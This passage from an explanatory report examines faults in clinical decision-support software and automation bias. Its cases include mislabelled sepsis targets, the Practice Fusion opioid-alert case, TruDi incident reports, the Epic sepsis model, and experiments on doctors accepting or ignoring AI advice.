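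Memorial Sloan Kettering also defended the use of artificial cases. It had started with data from real patients, but standards of care change quickly, and old records don't show the newest treatments. Anyone who trains a treatment model faces this problem, and real records also include practices that doctors have since abandoned. Artificial cases can be up to date, but they mainly represent the views of whoever writes them. According to STAT, IBM continued to claim that it had used data from real patients.

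Even a large set of real records may not represent the hospital where a system is used. Advisory Board's analysts warned that a system trained at one hospital may fail at another that has different patients or keeps its records differently.

### A poorly chosen target

A model learns to predict whatever its developer marks as the right answer in the training data, and this label is often a substitute for what clinicians want to know. For example, developers can't tell for certain from old records which patients had sepsis, so they might use a diagnosis code or an antibiotic prescription as the label. Both usually depend on a doctor having suspected an infection.

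Suppose 100 patients in a hospital have sepsis. Doctors recognise 80 of them and miss 20, whose records never mention it. A model trained on such records flags 76 of the 80 recognised cases and 4 of the 20 missed ones.

| Measured against | Cases found | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sepsis in the records | 76 of 80 | 95% |
| Sepsis in the patients | 80 of 100 | 80% |
| Sepsis that doctors missed | 4 of 20 | 20% |

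The developer would report that the model finds 95% of cases. Testing it on thousands more records from the same hospital would give the same result, because the test uses the same label as the training. The test would also count the 4 most valuable alerts as false alarms.

Doctors would have trouble noticing this fault because the alert would usually match their own judgment. Their checks would also be less useful, because the model would have learned to miss the same patients they do.

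Labels can also change meaning over time. If part of the rise in recorded sepsis in Massachusetts came from changes in record-keeping, a model trained at the start of that decade learned a different definition of sepsis from one trained at the end.

### Commercial influence

A developer can also choose the wrong target on purpose. Practice Fusion gave doctors free records software and earned part of its income from drug companies that paid for alerts. In *United States of America v. Practice Fusion, Inc* (2020), U.S. Department of Justice prosecutors described how one of these alerts came about.

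Starting in 2013, Practice Fusion talked with an opioid maker about using the software to check whether patients were suitable for long-term opioid treatment, including whether they had a history of substance abuse. The two companies instead developed an alert to increase sales of extended-release opioids. In a March 2015 presentation, Practice Fusion proposed basing the alert on the "brand objectives" of three opioid products. These included reaching patients who had never taken opioids and patients who were taking immediate-release opioids. In one version of its forecast, Practice Fusion estimated that the drug maker would gain 2,777 additional patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra revenue, for a fee of just under $1 million. An employee told colleagues to leave the expected return out of the written proposal and explain it to the client in person.

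The finished alert prompted doctors to assess a patient's pain and offered a list of treatments that included opioids whether or not they were medically appropriate. The drug maker's leading product was labeled only for severe pain that other treatments could not adequately control. The alert went off about 230 million times between 2016 and the spring of 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020).

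Doctors had little reason to be suspicious, because asking about pain is normal practice and they did not know who had paid for the question. Even a doctor who examined every suggestion critically would have struggled to see a pattern. If the forecast had been exactly right, the drug maker would have gained roughly one patient for every 83,000 times the alert went off. The comparison is crude, because the forecast and the alert count may cover different periods, but it shows why finding this kind of bias would require checking prescribing totals across thousands of practices.

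Justice Department data showed that doctors who saw the alert prescribed more opioids, sometimes to patients who didn't need them, according to WYSO (2020), a public radio station in Ohio. The federal prosecutor in Vermont said the opioid maker had rejected a plan to include addiction warnings in the alert. The doctors who saw the alert may already have had more patients in pain, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The published findings also don't connect the alert to particular overdoses.

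Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million and admitted taking kickbacks from an opioid maker, which the U.S. Department of Justice identified in a separate charging document as Purdue Pharma. The settlement also covered 13 other sponsored alerts, but the civil claims about those remain allegations, according to the department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*.

The software did what its designers intended, so an engineer who tested it against its specification would have passed it. The drug companies had allegedly helped to choose the guidelines behind such alerts and the criteria for triggering them, and in some cases had drafted the wording. To find the fault, a reviewer would have needed to know who wrote the specification and who paid for it. The agreement with prosecutors therefore required Practice Fusion to have an independent body approve any sponsored alert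 before release.

### Use outside the operational domain

Software can give good advice for the patients or conditions its developers planned for and meaningless advice elsewhere. Some systems withhold advice in situations they weren't designed for, as TCAS II does near the ground. Others depend on the operator to know when the advice doesn't apply.

QRISK2 is unsuitable for people over 85 and for people who already have cardiovascular disease, type 1 diabetes, moderate or severe kidney disease, or inherited very high cholesterol. Doctors should treat these patients as high-risk without calculating a score. Yet when NHS England ranked patients for review after the coding error, its top-priority group included people with inherently high-risk conditions who had scored below 20% and were not taking statins. Some may have developed the condition after the doctor calculated the score. For the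 rest, a low score would have been misleading even if SystmOne had matched every code correctly.

Sometimes the written domain describes the real world poorly. The Pitot probes on Air France 447 met requirements stricter than the certification standard, and neither the pilots nor the airline had taken the aircraft anywhere unusual. But the BEA found that most of the reported losses of airspeed readings in cruise had happened outside the icing conditions that the standard covered. Temperatures at high altitude were different from those in the standard, and scientists knew little about the size of the ice crystals in the clouds.

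Before the accident, Air France crews had reported nine cases of unreliable airspeed on the airline's A330s and A340s between May 2008 and March 2009, and a search of flight data after the accident found six more. The industry concentrated on improving the probes and assumed that the existing procedure covered the remaining risk, overlooking that crews repeatedly failed to apply it. As with MCAS on the 737 MAX, the safety assessment had classed the airspeed failure as "major" on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise it.

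If patients, equipment or clinical practice change after release, a system can also end up being used outside its intended domain without being moved to a new site, so hospitals need to monitor for drift.

### Invented content

A generative model builds its answer one word or word fragment at a time, choosing what is likely to follow the text so far. This process doesn't check each statement against the patient's record or a list of approved doses unless the developer adds a separate step for that. The model can therefore produce a fluent statement with no basis, which engineers call a hallucination. For example, a model summarising a consultation might add an allergy the patient never mentioned, and a model answering a dosing question might cite a guideline that doesn't exist.

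In one respect, such errors are easier to catch than a wrong QRISK2 score, because a doctor can look up a guideline or ask the patient about the allergy, whereas a percentage contains nothing specific to verify. But the false sentence looks just like the true ones around it, and checking takes time that the software was supposed to save.

An error that gets past the doctor can also spread. Once the doctor signs the summary, the invented allergy is part of the record, and a prescribing system that uses fixed rules will warn against penicillin. The next doctor who checks the source of the warning will find what looks like an ordinary entry by a colleague.

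Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, have tried to limit hallucinations in the products they review, according to a Reuters investigation republished by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). But in early 2025, about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in the agency's main unit for this work lost their jobs or chose to leave.

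No official investigation comparable to those into Air France 447 and QRISK2 seems to have found yet that someone was injured because a clinician or pilot acted on invented content. This could reflect gaps in reporting as much as a good safety record. The FDA's incident reports concern medical devices, and a doctor who asks a general-purpose chatbot a question may never record where the answer came from.

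### TruDi and the limits of incident reports

Even when incident reports exist, they may not identify the fault. The TruDi Navigation System shows sinus surgeons where their instruments are inside the patient's head. It had been on sale for about three years when its supplier, Acclarent, announced in 2021 that the software would use machine learning. The new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon picks.

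Reuters found, according to Tuoi Tre News, that the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the change. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of those reports alleged that the system had misinformed surgeons about the position of their instruments. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients reportedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

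Both stroke patients have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. In one case, the patient's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". If so, that would explain why he did not catch the error, since surgeons use navigation when they can't easily see where an instrument is. Reuters could not examine the records, which are under a court order. The other patient alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology before adding it to the product. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits. Its owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence of a causal link between the injuries and the navigation system or its AI.

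Reports rose from eight in about three years, which is fewer than three a year, to 100 in about four years, or 25 a year. That is roughly nine times as many, but the reports don't include how many operations surgeons performed with the system. Suppose, using invented figures, that they used it in 1,000 operations a year before the change and 10,000 a year afterwards. The rate would then have been about 2.7 reports per 1,000 operations before and 2.5 after, and the AI would have made no visible difference. With a smaller increase in use, the same reports would look much worse for the AI.

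A count of operations would not be enough to judge the device either. The FDA sometimes receives several reports of one incident, and many reports lack detail. Publicity about a device can prompt people to report problems they would otherwise not report. Surgeons can also damage an artery when operating without a navigation system, so an investigator would need to know how often that happens. The same surgeon performed both operations that led to the lawsuits, so they are weaker evidence about the device than two cases from different surgeons would be.

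To show that the AI was at fault, someone would need to compare the instrument's position on the screen with its true position, and then find out whether the difference came from the instrument tracking, the patient's scan or the new algorithm. The patients' injuries are reasonably clear from the public evidence, but that evidence isn't enough to assign TruDi to any row of the table of faults.

At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that the device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to problems with the display of data, but declined to explain each incident fully. The review was also not independent, since Medtronic was assessing its own product.

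Recalls are somewhat stronger evidence, because they normally follow a finding that something is wrong with the product. Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. That is about twice the rate for all devices the FDA authorised under similar rules. A recall can concern a cable or a battery, so these figures do not measure how often the AI's advice was wrong.

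## Why people accept wrong advice

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated suggestions, produces two kinds of error. A commission error is following wrong automated advice, such as giving antibiotics because of a false sepsis alert even though the chart points to something else. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no prompt, such as when no alert goes off and a nurse overlooks a patient who is getting worse.

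Accepting wrong advice is best described as bias when the operator had better information available and either didn't look at it or disregarded it. The GPs who acted on faulty QRISK2 scores had nothing to compare them with, so the term fits their case less well.

Psychologists have proposed several causes. Checking advice takes more effort than accepting it. People learn to trust a system that is usually right, and they still trust it when it is wrong. An operator with several jobs can't watch everything at once. People who share a task with a machine or a colleague may also feel less responsible for it. These causes all occur together in a real cockpit or ward, so separating them takes experiments.

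### Students and pilots in simulated cockpits

Much of the early evidence comes from flight simulations in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's 1998 report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and had to press the right button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge went into the red. There were 100 such events. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. It gave no prompt for six events and a wrong instruction for six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right, so any conflict meant the aid was wrong.

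| Type of event | Average correct responses with the aid | Without the aid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 88 events the aid announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 (by subtraction) |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. They also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. They still did better overall, because they gave about 11 more correct responses than the other students on the ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the twelve events where the aid failed. If their behaviour had stayed the same, the aid would have made their overall performance worse if it had failed on more than about 20% of events instead of 12%.

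Adding a second person made little difference to the number of errors in another experiment, in which 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. One member of each pair flew and pressed the buttons. The other helped to watch the instruments while doing multiplication problems, which stood in for a copilot's other duties. Across all groups, the average was 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of a possible six of each. Two people who rely on the same aid tend to miss the same events, so the second adds little, just as a doctor adds little to software when both fail on the same patients.

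Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction didn't help measurably, and neither did training that told students they must check. Training that explained automation bias reduced commission errors from 3.84 with the ordinary instructions to 2.59, but left omission errors unchanged. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern in the *International Journal of Aviation Psychology*.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) also found both kinds of error among professional pilots of aircraft with electronic displays, who represent airline crews better than students earning course credit do. Making some of the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The experiment can't show whether feeling responsible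 makes pilots careful or careful pilots tend to feel responsible.

Mosier and colleagues also found that when pilots described how they had reached their decisions, they were likely to "remember" signs that were absent but that they would have expected to see. A pilot who tells incident investigators that the instruments agreed with the warning may therefore be sincerely mistaken.

### Which causes the experiments support

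Divided attention can't explain the students' errors by itself, because students without the aid had the same joystick task and the same gauges to watch, and they missed almost nothing. It may still contribute to the errors, since someone with nothing else to do might check even a trusted aid.

The evidence on saved effort is mixed. Students with the aid followed the target no better than students without it, and they rated the task as equally difficult and their own effort as equally high. If the aid saved them effort, they didn't notice it or use it to follow the target better. But a further experiment by Skitka suggests that people often make commission errors because they haven't looked.

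In that experiment, 70 students imagined being a pilot whose computer reports a fire in one engine while the gauges show that the other engine is failing. They chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, each stating how reliable the computer and the gauges were. The students mostly chose the more reliable source. When the two were equally reliable, some students leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges, but the group had no significant preference for the computer. So people gave the contrary evidence proper weight when it was in front of them, and the students in the simulator had probably not looked at it. This evidence is indirect because a written story also removes the workload and the time limit.

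The evidence that learned trust leads people to accept wrong advice is mixed. The aid in the first experiment gave correct instructions 94% of the time. The students guessed 82% on average, but still followed most of the wrong instructions. However, students who thought the aid made more mistakes committed fewer errors (a correlation of −0.44), as one would expect if trust mattered.

The highest correlation was with diffused responsibility. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" tended to make more commission errors (correlation 0.66) and more omission errors (0.44). But they answered these questions after the flights, and someone who had just spent an hour following the aid might well describe it that way. The correlations also come from only 39 students. The attempts to change responsibility directly, by adding a crew member or imposing accountability, made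 no clear difference.

Researchers often call this "complacency". Alberdi (2009) argued that the word can be misleading for omission errors with alerting tools. When an operator sees something ambiguous and gets no alert, it is sensible to treat the lack of an alert as evidence that nothing is wrong, because a good tool would probably have flagged a problem. With a good tool, this inference will usually be right. How much weight the lack of an alert deserves depends on the case, the operator's skill and the design of the tool.

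### Radiologists given false ratings

A radiologist reading a mammogram must judge the same image that the software judged, and has no second instrument that is always right. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating supposedly from an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

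| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were right, and experience made a clear difference only when they were wrong. A hospital with a good system could therefore see its junior radiologists match their seniors for months, and discover the gap in skill only when the system failed. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious an image was, which in practice could lead to needless biopsies.

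The suggestions in the main set were right 70% of the time. Weighting the table's figures accordingly gives an overall accuracy of roughly 62% for inexperienced readers, 64% for moderately experienced readers and 71% for very experienced readers, so only the last group did as well as the suggestions they were checking.

The ten correct ratings at the start probably helped to build trust, but every radiologist saw them, so their effect is unknown. The table also doesn't show how the radiologists would have rated the same images without a suggestion. A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, made that comparison. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are weak bulges in an artery, in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called 7 of 30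 readings unremarkable, compared with 19 without AI. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

Experience may fully protect people from accepting wrong advice on some tasks and only partly on others, but the groups studied were too small to settle this. For an assurance case, it is sensible to assume that evidence from consultants doesn't apply to trainees, who may be the ones on duty at night.

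In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents gave a reason each time they revised an assessment after seeing AI output. When they changed the rating itself, the reasons were fairly evenly split between a finding they had overlooked, greater trust in the AI than in their own first judgement, and other or unclear reasons. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. An overlooked finding is a good reason to revise a rating, and the software is meant to catch such findings. A rise in confidence with no new look at the image is more worrying, because the agreement between doctor and software then looks stronger than the evidence justifies.

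The measured rate of automation bias also depends on how researchers count it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with radiology residents, counted automation bias whenever a resident's answer matched the AI's deliberately wrong one. This rule would count residents as biased even if they might have made the same mistake without the AI, particularly on hard images.

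### Wrong advice from language models

Language models explain their advice in fluent prose, which could plausibly make a wrong answer more convincing than a bare rating would be. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no study that had tested this directly. Researchers have instead tested whether wrong advice from a language model makes doctors' diagnoses worse.

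Qazi and colleagues ran one of the first such trials, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, in the summer of 2025. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

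Physicians given clean recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physician's first choice was correct in 90.5% of cases with clean recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones. If the whole gap in reasoning scores came from the three altered cases, the gap on those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so even 28 points may understate the effect on those who read the advice.

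The course didn't make these physicians immune to wrong advice. Whether it helped is unknown, because there was no untrained group. There was also no group without ChatGPT, so the gap between the two groups combines the harm of being misled with the loss of the right advice that the other group received. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did include a baseline. Incorrect AI advice lowered their accuracy significantly below that baseline, so at least part of the damage comes from being misled.

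Wrong advice does not always do much harm. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), less experienced physicians diagnosed rare blood diseases better when they saw a model's list of possible diagnoses, while specialists did not improve. Biased lists greatly reduced the improvement.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) followed up with *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial of 72 physicians trained in AI who could consult ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations were again wrong, this time for every physician. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light accuracy rating for each case. The researchers derived the ratings from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than those who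 did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial also bears on the causes of automation bias. The colours indicated which recommendations deserved suspicion but added no medical facts. Because the physicians did better with them, some probably had the knowledge to catch an error and hadn't used it, which fits the failure to look in the cockpit experiments. Alternatively, physicians may have rejected any advice with a bad colour without examining it, in which case they had moved their trust from one automated system to another.

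### Planted errors and real ones

Researchers plant errors because natural ones can be too rare to study. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) included a randomised trial in which pathologists made 5,264 assessments with AI help, and the AI's prediction was wrong in only 120 (2.3%). By contrast, Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions in their main set wrong, and both ChatGPT trials used 50%, an error rate no hospital would knowingly accept.

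Experiments that use written cases could overstate or understate how often people accept wrong advice at work. Participants can't re-examine the patient or ask a colleague, and their decisions have no consequences, so they may accept advice more readily than they would at work. But when half of the cases contain wrong advice, participants have more reason to be suspicious than they would in practice. The mix of cases can also change how people judge. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that radiologists may unconsciously shift their threshold for calling an image abnormal when their reading list contains more cancers than usual.

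Planted errors also differ in kind from a model's own errors. Researchers choose clinically significant mistakes to plant, whereas a model makes mistakes on cases that may also be hard for the doctor.

For this reason, the most useful recent experiment may be one that did not deliberately plant wrong advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 physicians in dermatology on 16 questions each. The physicians answered first, then saw a language model's answer and its cited sources. They rated whether each source supported the model's answer and could change their own answers. Judging by the 192 questions that three physicians each rated, the model was wrong on about one in eight.

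Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers after seeing the advice and abandoned 23 correct ones. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 65% of the time. The inexperienced radiologists did much worse, though the figures aren't directly comparable. Chanda and colleagues counted only cases in which the physician had already found the right answer, and the procedure made everyone commit to an answer and read the sources, two steps a busy doctor may skip.

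The most important factor was whether physicians thought the sources supported the model's answer. When they thought no source supported the wrong answer, they kept their own correct one in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. Physicians who saw support had looked at the evidence and it misled them, so failure to check is not the whole explanation. It may matter less as systems get better at supplying evidence that looks convincing. The numbers are small, and the physicians who saw support may also have faced harder questions.

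None of these experiments varied the error rate alone, so they can't show directly whether rarer errors make people more or less vigilant. The two simulator experiments provide a hint, because the second had the same number of errors in half as many flights, doubling the errors per flight. Students with the ordinary training followed 3.84 of 6 wrong instructions in the second experiment, compared with 3.92 in the first. Doubling the frequency seems to have made almost no difference, although the experiments used separate groups of students and the comparison provides little evidence about errors as rare as one in fifty.

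### High accuracy and little time

As a system improves, people will probably accept a larger share of its remaining errors, partly because checking finds an error less often. Suppose, with invented figures, that a proper check takes three minutes and always exposes a wrong recommendation. If 30% of recommendations are wrong, a doctor finds an average of one error for every 10 minutes of checking. If 2% are wrong, finding one takes an average of two and a half hours. The doctor spends most of that time confirming correct recommendations when there are other patients to see.

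Another reason is that the doctor's own disagreement becomes weaker evidence. Take a yes-or-no question that the doctor alone answers correctly 80% of the time, and assume that the doctor's errors and the software's are independent. The chance that the doctor is right when the two disagree is:

(0.8 × chance software is wrong) ÷ (0.8 × chance software is wrong + 0.2 × chance software is right)

If a doctor working alone is right 80% of the time and the software is right 70% of the time, the doctor is right in 63% of their disagreements and should usually stand firm. If the software is right 98% of the time, the doctor is right in less than 8% of disagreements, or 16 of the 212 that would occur in 1,000 cases. A doctor who always accepted the software's answer would make 20 errors in those 1,000 cases instead of 200, but would accept every mistake the software made.

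Deferring is the best policy for a doctor who can't tell the 16 cases from the other 196, so it would be odd to call that doctor biased. The students in the simulator had no such excuse, because they could have settled the matter by glancing at a gauge. Most clinical decisions fall between these two situations, because some evidence is available, but it takes time to find and doesn't fully settle the question. The review of AI in medical education reports that people defer to the software more as its output becomes harder to verify.

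Time pressure leads people to accept more wrong advice because it limits how many recommendations they can check. If a doctor has time to check a quarter of them, picks at random and catches 80% of the errors in that quarter, 80% of the wrong advice gets through. With half as much time, 90% gets through. The doctor could do much better by checking the recommendations most likely to be wrong, but these are hard to pick out when the advice is fluent and usually correct.

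There is little direct evidence on how time pressure affects people's acceptance of wrong advice. Physicians in the first ChatGPT trial had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, but both groups had the same limit, so the trial can't show what a tighter one would do. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reported on an editorial about a trial of deliberately biased AI advice, in which Rohan Khera of Yale and colleagues predicted that the usual time pressures on clinicians would compound the errors. That is reasonable, but nobody in these trials measured it. Pilots have so little time to respond to a resolution advisory that they can only decide in advance whether to trust the system.

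## Why people ignore correct advice

Operators also make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice, represented by *r* in the formula for a human check. A nurse may dismiss a sepsis alert for a patient who does have sepsis, or a pilot may switch off a terrain warning when there is a mountain ahead. Some operators have learned from false alarms that a warning usually means nothing. Others trust their own judgement over that of a system that is more accurate than they are.

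### Rare events and false alarms

Even an accurate alert will be wrong most of the time if it looks for something rare. How often it is wrong depends on the prevalence (the share of patients who have the condition), the sensitivity (the share of those patients the system flags) and the specificity (the share of the other patients it correctly leaves alone). The share of alerts that are correct is the positive predictive value, or PPV:

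PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

With a prevalence of 1%, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, this gives:

PPV = 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.0495) ≈ 15%

In 10,000 patients, 100 have the condition and the system flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 patients. Staff therefore get between five and six false alerts for each true one. If 10% of patients had the condition, 67% of the same system's alerts would be correct, so a developer who tests an alert on an unusually sick group will get a higher figure than an ordinary ward will see.

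An alert with a low PPV can still be worth responding to. At a PPV of 15%, responding is worthwhile if catching one true case matters more than avoiding 5.5 needless checks. That is probably true of sepsis, since a check takes minutes and a missed case can be fatal. But staff who respond to hundreds of false alerts tend to respond less to all alerts, including true ones, because they can't tell which are true without checking. This decline is called alert fatigue.

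### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells electronic records software to hospitals, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan, who had 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays.

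At a standard alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of all stays and detected 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity). Only 12% of flagged stays involved sepsis (its positive predictive value), so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

Even a correct alert may be useless if staff already know what it tells them. Of the 6,971 hospital stays the sepsis model flagged, only 183 (one in 38) involved a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. One reason may be that the model used antibiotic orders as an input, so it was partly detecting that a doctor already suspected an infection.

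Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It objected that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had not tuned the model as a hospital would. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, responded in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. A higher threshold would probably have reduced the false alerts, but the model, which already missed two-thirds of the cases, would then have missed more.

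In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, according to Epic, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. For a fair comparison, the researchers set the threshold in each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

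| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Specificity | PPV per visit | Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 83% | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 88% | 26% | 26 |
| Emory | 3.5% | 94% | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 96% | 20% | 21 |

The new version was better than the old one at every site. At the same sensitivity, the old version's PPV was only 7% to 14%. The model had its highest specificity at MetroHealth, but because sepsis was rarest there, its alerts were correct less often than in Oregon.

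Alerts aren't always better where sepsis is more common, though. The original Epic sepsis model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Very sick patients without sepsis can look like patients with it, so specificity falls as prevalence rises.

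The figures in the last column of the table are much worse than the PPVs suggest because the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, so the score of one patient without sepsis can exceed the threshold repeatedly. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found the same gap in another test of the second version. The PPV was 14.5% per hospital stay but about 4% per prediction, or roughly 24 false alerts for each true one.

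Even these figures may overstate the model's performance. The four-site study counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both. The number of recorded sepsis cases did not rise after the new version arrived, which suggests this effect was small.

### When an override is a mistake

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, interactions and doses, and doctors override many of these warnings. In a 2006 review, *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, van der Sijs and colleagues found override rates of 49% to 96%.

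An override rate doesn't show whether doctors were wrong to override. Suppose two hospitals each get 1,000 alerts, of which 100 are correct, and doctors in both override 900, a rate of 90%. In the first hospital, they accept exactly the 100 correct alerts, so no override does any harm. In the second, they override at random and dismiss 90 of the correct ones.

To tell these hospitals apart, someone has to review the patients' records. Nanji, Slight and colleagues did this in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014). Doctors had overridden about 53% of the alerts, and the reviewers judged 53% of the overrides in their sample appropriate. If the sample was representative, doctors wrongly dismissed about a quarter of all alerts. The reviewers agreed with 92% of overrides of allergy warnings, but with only 12% of overrides of advice about patients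 with poor kidney function. A hospital that cut both types equally would lose some of its most useful warnings.

*Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit* (2018) also tracked harm. Reviewers judged about 82% of 2,448 overrides appropriate. Actual or potential drug injuries followed 2.7 of every 100 appropriate overrides and 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate ones. Inappropriate overrides made up less than a fifth of the total but accounted for more than half of the actual or potential injuries.

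Override rates can also fall with time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists in one US health system as they read 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs. In the first year after the AI arrived, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged. By the second year they rejected 12%, whereas alert fatigue would have raised the rate. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it carefully, and agreement rates can't show which. Some radiologists still rejected half of the AI's findings after five years.

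### Experts who give advice too little weight

People also reject good advice for reasons other than false alarms. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 radiologists estimate the probability of abnormalities on chest X-rays, with and without an AI's estimates (*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, working paper 2023, revised 2026). Most of these abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers used the pooled opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the right answer.

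The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its estimates did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy, even though they took the estimates into account and moved 18% closer to them. Their answers improved when the AI rated an abnormality as very unlikely, and got worse when its estimate was uncertain.

To find out why, the researchers modelled how the radiologists combined the two sources. The model uses log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

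log-odds after seeing the AI = 0.26 × (evidence from the AI) + 0.88 × (own log-odds)

Someone who weighed both sources correctly would give each a weight of 1. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an abnormality at 20%, and the AI gives a result that is ten times as likely if the abnormality is present as if it is absent. If the two sources are independent, the correct estimate rises to 71%. With the weights from the experiment, it rises only to 35%.

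Underweighting alone can't explain why the AI's help sometimes did harm, because a radiologist who gave good evidence too little weight would still move in the right direction, just not far enough. In the best-fitting model, radiologists also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray, so they could count the same shadow twice. People can therefore give a system too little weight on average and still follow it into errors, as the mammogram readers in the previous section did.

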